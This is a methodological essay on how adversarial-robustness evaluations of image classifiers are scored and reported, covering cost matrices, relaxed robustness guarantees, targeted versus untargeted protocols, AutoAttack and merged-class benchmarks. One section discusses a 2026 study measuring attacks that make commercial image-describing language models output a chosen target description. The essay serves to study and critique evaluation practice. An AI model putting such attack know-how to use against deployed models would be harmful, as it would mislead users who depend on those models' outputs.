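Ordinary classification errors show the same kind of reversal. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) reproduces results from a competition that reports accuracy separately from the cost of confusing poisonous and edible species. One entry classified 76.1% of the photographs correctly and had an average cost of 0.168. Another classified only 70.8% correctly, but its average cost was 0.070. Labelling a poisonous species as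 edible carries a penalty of 100, so the two entries made this mistake in at most 0.17% and 0.07% of cases. Such small differences barely affect accuracy, but they determine the ranking by cost.

### Training a network against costly errors

Zhang and Evans (2018) used cost matrices to train networks in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They argue that no one has managed to make a classifier robust against every possible confusion, and that training for this wastes much of a network's capacity on resisting changes that no attacker would benefit from.

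Their method relies on certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no perturbation within the limit can produce a given label. For image $i$ and wrong class $k$, the method computes a lower bound $J_{ik}$ on how far the true class's logit stays above that of class $k$ under any permitted perturbation. If $J_{ik}$ is positive, the attacker cannot make the model predict class $k$. An image is cost-sensitive robust if $J_{ik}$ is positive for every class in $\Omega_{y_i}$, the set of wrong labels that have a cost for its true class. The cost-sensitive robust error is computed over images whose true class has at least one such label, and is the share of them that are not certified as cost-sensitive robust.

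When costs differ in size, Zhang and Evans use the robust cost instead:

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{k \in \Omega_{y_i}} C_{y_i k}\;\mathbb{1}\big[J_{ik} < 0\big]$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of images whose class has a costly wrong label, and the outer sum runs over those images. The robust cost adds up the costs of all the costly labels that the certificate fails to rule out, but an attack produces only one label. If the certificate fails to rule out three edible species for a poisonous fungus, the image contributes 300 to the robust cost under the *FungiTastic* matrix, but only 100 to the expected cost of an attack that reaches one of them. A failed certificate also does not prove that an attack exists, so the robust cost can overstate the cost of real attacks.

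Zhang and Evans compared their networks with ones trained to resist all changes equally. The table gives the cost-sensitive robust error for some of their tasks. The perturbation bound was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Costly changes | Trained against all changes | Trained against costly changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
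| MNIST: even digit to any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: cat to airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10: animal to vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The method generally helps most when the network's owner considers only a few changes of class harmful. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10. However, the part of the training objective that rewards robustness ignores every change the owner has declared harmless, so the network may become easier to fool in those ways.

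They also tried costs loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Raising a digit cost the square of the difference, so changing 8 to 9 cost 1 and changing 4 to 9 cost 25, even though 4 and 9 look alike and were one of the hardest pairs to protect. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

Zhang and Evans admit that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to deeper networks and medical images, where labelling a malignant tumour as benign is much worse than the reverse. Their classifier adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent label. The distance within which no costly error can occur is

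$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $p_A$ is the share of the most frequent label and $p_B$ is the share of the most frequent costly label. In the standard version, $p_B$ is the share of the runner-up, whatever it is.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a picture of a husky with noise added gets the label "Siberian husky" 60% of the time, "Eskimo dog" 30% of the time and each non-dog label at most 1% of the time. The standard guarantee holds for perturbations up to a length of 0.19. If only non-dog labels count as errors, the guarantee extends to 0.64. The network and the picture are the same in both cases, so the guarantee extends further only because it rules out fewer labels.

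### Robustness within a set of labels

Leino and Fredrikson relax the definition of robustness without using costs. They began with an idea borrowed from top-5 accuracy. Let $F^k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ classes with the highest logits. A classifier is top-$k$ robust at $x$ if no permitted perturbation changes this set:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F^k(x) = F^k(x')$$

A top-k robust classifier may still change the order of its top k classes. Suppose a perturbation can change the gap between any two logits by at most 2. If an image's logits are 9.0 for the husky, 8.5 for the Eskimo dog and −2 for the container ship, an attacker may be able to reverse the order of the two dogs but cannot bring the ship into the top two. The classifier is therefore top-2 robust on this image, but it may not be top-1 robust.

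However, top-2 robustness is not always easier to achieve than ordinary robustness. If the logits are 9.0 for the husky, 5.0 for the Eskimo dog and 4.5 for the malamute, a perturbation too small to displace the husky from first place may still move the malamute ahead of the Eskimo dog. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-$K$ robustness, which requires the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes to stay the same for at least one $k$ up to $K$. Any classifier that is robust in the ordinary sense meets this requirement with $k = 1$.

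Relaxed top-$K$ robustness still allows a husky and a container ship to share a set. Affinity robustness prevents this by requiring the stable set $F^k(x)$ to fit within one affinity set, a group of classes that the assessor has listed in advance as allowed to go together. If all dogs form one affinity set, the first example passes. An attacker may be able to choose between the two breeds, but cannot get any label outside the dogs.

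Leino and Fredrikson trained networks that return no label when they cannot certify the required property. They tested the networks on CIFAR-100 and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use. The table shows how often the correct label was in a certified set and how often the network returned no label.

| Dataset | What the certificate covers | Correct and certified | No label |
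|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Each class may join highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | As above, plus two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | Any set of up to 3 labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels from one coarse class | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Any set of up to 5 labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |

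Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring. But the relaxed objective also seems to help training. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five labels certified a single label for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected.

The EuroSAT classes also show when a relaxed guarantee is reasonable. A satellite image of a road through farmland can fairly be called "highway" or "annual crop", so an attacker who switches the prediction from one to the other has not caused a real error. This does not apply to a clear photograph of a single Siberian husky, for which "Eskimo dog" is wrong.

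### Choosing the costs

The main objection to all these methods is that the evaluator chooses the costs and groups, and can use them to excuse a weak model. For example, applying the snake competition's costs of 5, 2, 2 and 1 to the two attacks on fungi reverses their ranking, even though the labels stay the same. Attack A then has a total cost of 1,445 and Attack B 1,000.

The EuroSAT experiment is open to the same objection. Leino and Fredrikson proposed the set containing highways and rivers after finding that their standard network had trouble certifying images of them. Their reasons are sensible, since a road and a river can look alike in a 64 by 64 pixel image. But someone who wanted to hide a weakness would also look for the classes that the model confuses and then declare those confusions acceptable.

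Newer models that describe pictures in words have no fixed list of classes, which makes the choice harder to avoid. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's description of the attacked image is similar enough to its description of a target image, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeats the calculation with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for 19 models to show how much the success rate depends on the threshold.

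The best way to keep an evaluator from hiding a high fooling rate behind a generous cost matrix is to publish the ordinary rate next to the cost-based figure. Leino and Fredrikson do the equivalent by giving the standard result for each dataset alongside the relaxed ones, so a reader who rejects their affinity sets can still use the standard figure of 74.9%. Publishing both figures does not show that the cost matrix is right.

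Whether confusing two similar classes counts as a successful attack depends on how people will use the classifier. Mopuri and colleagues likewise would set their similarity threshold differently for household, commercial and military systems. Zhang and Evans note that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious cost matrices for meaningful security applications, and ImageNet's 1,000 general classes have the same problem. Labelling a husky as an Eskimo dog does no harm in an app that finds photographs of dogs, but in a service that matches lost pets with photographs by breed, it could prevent the owner from ever finding the dog.

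## Choosing a protocol and reporting the result

A protocol specifies which wrong labels an attack aims for and which ones count as a success. Researchers use several protocols on ImageNet, and confusions between similar classes can make up most of the score under one and none of it under another.

### From sled dogs to random targets

The simplest protocol keeps all 1,000 classes and counts any wrong label as a successful attack. Many researchers avoid it on ImageNet because, as Kurakin and colleagues noted in 2016, an attack may only change the label from one dog breed to another.

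Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran untargeted attacks over the whole test set. On ImageNet, they gave each of 1,000 random images a random target class, then reported both the classifier's accuracy and how often the attack produced the target class. They explain in a footnote that they used targeted attacks on ImageNet because confusion between similar classes, such as a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, "may not be meaningful".

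Success in a targeted attack is stronger evidence that an attack method works, because reaching one chosen class is harder than reaching any wrong class. For a defender, robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to argue than robustness to targeted ones.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, followed the advice when testing a defence, and they too give similar dog breeds as the reason. Their ImageNet accuracies are all for attacks with random or least-likely targets. They also trained the network on targeted attacks, and penalised it for giving different logits to a clean image and its attacked version. Under white-box attacks with a bound of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

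In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) objected that the advice does not extend to defences, because a network that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks. They then attacked the released network at the same bound, cutting its accuracy to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% with an untargeted attack.

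The collapse does not show that random targets had hidden the weakness, since random targets also exposed it. The original attacks had simply been too short. Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps, and Engstrom and colleagues up to 1,000. (Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models.)

After a targeted attack, the classifier may keep the correct label, give the target label or give another wrong label. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, these outcomes occurred in 0.6%, 98.6% and 0.8% of cases, respectively. If the attacker targets "container ship" with an image of a husky and the classifier labels it "Eskimo dog", accuracy falls but the target success rate doesn't rise. Switching to random targets therefore keeps confusions between breeds out of the success rate, but they can still lower the accuracy that Kannan and colleagues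 reported.

*Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) repeats the German shepherd example and recommends targeted attacks for evaluation, but omits the earlier exception for defences.

### What random targets can hide

Suppose a perturbation can change the gap between any two logits by up to 2, and a photograph has logits of 9.0 for "husky", 8.5 for "Eskimo dog" and less than 6 for every other class. An untargeted attacker can change the label to "Eskimo dog". An attacker with a random target succeeds only if the target is "Eskimo dog", a chance of 1 in 999. If every image were like this one, the fooling rate would be 100% and the random-target success rate would be 0.1%.

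The gap is less extreme in real networks, but it can still be large. Ma and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose owner could report a robust accuracy of 47.6%, using the untargeted attack, or 72.0%, using the forced one.

Attacks that target the least likely class are even less likely to reveal confusion among similar classes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. One suggested reason is that greater sensitivity to the differences between dog breeds makes a classifier more accurate but lets a smaller perturbation change the label. Some of the paper's comparisons use least-likely targets, which should be the least able to detect this effect because the least likely class for a dog is rarely another breed.

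An untargeted test, by contrast, shows whether the attacker can change the label, but not whether the attacker has any control over the new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely cited checklist for testing defences, recommends using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which. It has no item on which wrong labels an untargeted attack produced.

The invented results below show how the choice of protocol can change the ranking of two attacks. Attack A takes many small steps and stops as soon as the model mislabels the image, and attack B takes one large step. Both start from the same 1,000 correctly classified images.

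| Protocol | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, any wrong label counts | 98% | 80% |
| Same attacked images, only labels outside the group count | 39% | 64% |
| New run with random targets, only the target counts | 90% | 15% |

A has the higher fooling rate. B leads when confusions within the group are excluded, because its single step often overshoots the similar classes. With random targets, A leads again by a wide margin, because a single step rarely reaches a particular class. The 39% therefore reflects A's goal rather than the limit of its strength. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that B is more dangerous.

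A paper needs the untargeted protocol to support a claim that a network is robust. To show that an attacker can cause serious errors, it needs a targeted attack or one that must move the prediction outside the group of similar classes.

### AutoAttack's nine targets

Researchers often test their own defences with attacks too weak to break them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so it needs no tuning. Across more than 50 published classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack was almost always lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

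AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success. Two of its four attacks aim at particular classes, but for each image they try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Nine classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. For an ImageNet photo of a husky, most of the nine will probably be other dog breeds.

Aiming at a class is also less strict here than in a targeted attack. One of the two attacks, a version of PGD, is designed only to raise the target's logit above that of the true class. If the target is "Eskimo dog" and the label becomes "malamute", the attack has still succeeded.

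This concentrates the effort where changing the label is usually easiest, so AutoAttack tests a defence much more strictly than random targets do. Its targeted attacks can miss a class with a low score but a nearby boundary, like the container ship in the earlier DeepFool example, although its two untargeted attacks may still find it.

AutoAttack's choice of targets also makes it a poor way to measure the within-group share, because a high share would partly reflect which classes were targeted. An assessor could instead target the nine highest-scoring classes outside the source group, but would also have to check the final label, which could still be another dog, as with GHA.

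### Merging the classes

Another way to deal with similar classes is to merge them. Restricted ImageNet, described in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), keeps some of the animal classes and combines them into a few super-classes. The paper's stated reason is that adversarial training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation, so removing confusions between breeds seems to be a side effect. The paper's text mentions eight super-classes, but its table lists nine. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) has the same table and gives the number as nine.

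| Super-class | ImageNet classes merged |
|---|---|
| Dog | 118 |
| Bird | 21 |
| Insect | 20 |
| Primate | 18 |
| Fish | 9 |
| Cat | 5 |
| Turtle | 5 |
| Crab | 4 |
| Frog | 3 |
| Total | 203 |

On Restricted ImageNet, an attack on a husky image has to make the network classify it as a different kind of animal. But the dataset also omits 797 ImageNet classes, including wolves, foxes and all vehicles, so the attacker has far fewer wrong labels to target. Robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet therefore differs from the robust accuracy the same network would have on full ImageNet if breed confusions were ignored.

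Dogs make up 58% of the merged classes. Unless the assessor rebalances the images, a classifier that labels every image "dog" is 58% accurate. An attack that fails on dogs but succeeds on everything else would also leave overall accuracy at 58%, so the assessor should report accuracy for each super-class.

The way of merging matters too. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) evaluates existing classifiers on the nine super-classes by averaging the logits of each one's members. Suppose a photograph has logits of 9.0 for the husky, 8.5 for the Eskimo dog, 1 for each of the other 116 dogs and 2 for each of the five cats. The dogs average

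$$\frac{9.0 + 8.5 + 116 \times 1}{118} = 1.13,$$

and the cats average 2, so the merged classifier answers "cat", although every cat is 7 logits behind the husky. Using the highest logit in each super-class gives 9.0 against 2 and the answer "dog".

For its own classifier, the paper uses the logit of the first class in each super-class, which for dogs is presumably the Chihuahua. It reports a lead of 1.75 percentage points over earlier methods with a bound of 4/255. That lead is fewer than five of the 256 test images, and the different ways of merging classes could easily account for it.

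It is simpler to leave the classifier unchanged and look up which group its predicted label belongs to. The same attacked images then provide both the ordinary fooling rate and the out-of-group rate.

### Scoring by a broader label

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* uses a rule of this kind for pictures generated from a description. The researchers removed overly general entries from WordNet by hand and then chose a broader label for each ImageNet class, such as "boat" for "canoe". An attack on a canoe picture succeeds only if the new label is not a type of boat, so "gondola" counts as a failure.

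Five attacks were run with the ordinary labels and again with the broader ones. The table gives their average success rates over several classifiers for images built with ResNet-50, alone or with an added image transformation.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary labels | ResNet-50, broader labels | With transformation, ordinary labels | With transformation, broader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSUR (the paper's own) | 62.0% | 47.9% | 75.8% | 57.4% |
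| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% | 27.5% | 3.2% |

With ResNet-50 alone, VENOM moves from fourth place to second. With the transformation, InSUR loses first place to MI-FGSM.

MI-FGSM's rate rises from 58.8% to 63.7% under what should be the stricter rule, so something other than the rule must have changed. The researchers generated new pictures for the broader labels, and the attacks had a new goal. The rate also covers only pictures whose unattacked version the classifier gets right, and more of those versions count as correct when "gondola" is accepted for a canoe. The table therefore shows that the whole protocol affects the ranking, but not how much of the change comes from the scoring rule. To measure that, the researchers would have to score the same attacked pictures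 under both rules.

### Scoring by the similarity of descriptions

*One Attack to Fool Them All*, the September 2026 study of models that describe pictures in words, has no class labels to compare. Instead, a language model rates how closely the description of the attacked image matches that of the attacker's target image. If $s_i$ is this rating for image $i$, the success rate at a threshold $\tau$ is

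$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[s_i > \tau\big],$$

with $\tau = 0.5$ in the main results. The scoring instructions reserve 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions with the same general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with details missing or a different perspective. They also say to ignore fine detail, so a description of the wrong breed of dog would probably still match a target that shows a dog.

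The score measures how close the model's answer is to the target, so an attack can fail even when the answer is badly wrong. If the source is a husky and the target a street market, for example, the answer "a container ship" is a failure. If the source and target both show dogs, an attack might pass while changing the answer very little. Accidental matches seem rare in this study, because the weakest attack passed on only 0.6% of images on average across ten commercial models.

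Success rates fall as the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and many are near zero at the strictest settings. Over most of the range, the study's own attack has a higher success rate than the one rival in this comparison. The comparison leaves out the other five rivals, so their ranking could depend more on the threshold.

The study also reports the average similarity, which needs no threshold and can rank attacks differently from the success rate. Against Qwen 3.5 with a bound of 12/255, MPCAttack succeeded on more images than the study's own attack (75% versus 71%) but had a lower average similarity (0.619 versus 0.636).

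### The report, in order

The following order puts the figures that need the fewest assumptions first. The example is invented and uses 10,000 correctly classified images, of which 1,300 show canines.

| Step | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooling rate of an untargeted attack | 9,200 of 10,000, or 92% |
| 2 | Similarity measure, threshold and list of classes | WordNet group "canine", 130 classes, no threshold |
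| 3 | Within-group share, contribution to total fooling, ratio to chance | 1,050 of 1,250, or 84%; 1,050 of 9,200, or 11.4%; 6.5 |
| 4 | Within-group share of the same network's clean errors | 90% |
| 5 | Share of the group's images that leave it, untargeted and forced | 15.4% and 95% |
| 6 | Perturbation bound | L-infinity, 4/255, repeated at 1, 2 and 8 |

In this example, the attack's errors are slightly less concentrated than the network's ordinary errors, so the attack did not create the concentration. The forced attack moves almost every canine out of the group, so the 84% is not evidence of protection. A reader who only wants to know how often the network stays correct can stop after step 1.

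An assessor who runs several attacks should combine their results image by image, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and another fools it on images 5 to 10. Each attack succeeds on 60% of the images, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all ten. The same applies to the forced attack in step 5, where one outside class may work when another fails.

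For step 6, the checklist recommends plotting success against perturbation size until the attack succeeds on every image. It helps to plot the fooling rate and the out-of-group rate on the same axes. If half the labels change at 1/255 but half the images leave their group only at 3/255, leaving the group takes about three times the perturbation. For attacks without a fixed bound, such as DeepFool, the checklist recommends reporting perturbation size instead of success rate.

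### Errors that show in a results table

Many mistakes leave visible signs in the published numbers.

| Mistake | Sign in the table |
|---|---|
| Presenting the within-group share as the contribution to total fooling | The group supposedly supplies more successes than it has images |
| Counting images that the network already misclassified | The success rate is above zero with no perturbation |
| Claiming robustness from targeted attacks alone | Every column has a random or least-likely target |
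| Stopping the attack too early | Success rises markedly when the number of steps doubles |
| Changing from "dog" to "canine" partway through | The chance level changes from 11.7% to 12.9% |
| Comparing Restricted ImageNet with full ImageNet | Clean accuracy differs greatly between columns for similar networks |
| Using AutoAttack to measure concentration | Nearly all new labels were among the ten highest classes on the clean image |
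| Reporting the best single attack as the combined result | The combined success rate equals the highest individual rate |

Some of these signs may not indicate a problem. For instance, the best single attack may really have succeeded on every image where the others did, and almost any untargeted attack can produce new labels that already ranked high on the clean image.

Carlini and Wagner give an example of the mistake of counting images that the classifier already gets wrong. If a classifier is right on only 80% of clean images, an attack can succeed on the other 20% without changing them. Counting those images inflates the fooling rate and lowers the average perturbation. It also mixes ordinary errors with those caused by the attack, which pulls the within-group share towards the clean baseline and makes step 4 uninformative.

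Readers cannot tell whether researchers chose the groups or the threshold after seeing the results. The best remedy is to publish a file with the source class, clean prediction and post-attack label of every image. The checklist already asks researchers to release their code and trained models, but rerunning an attack takes time and computing power. With the file, a reader who disagrees about which classes are similar can recalculate the concentration figures in a few minutes.
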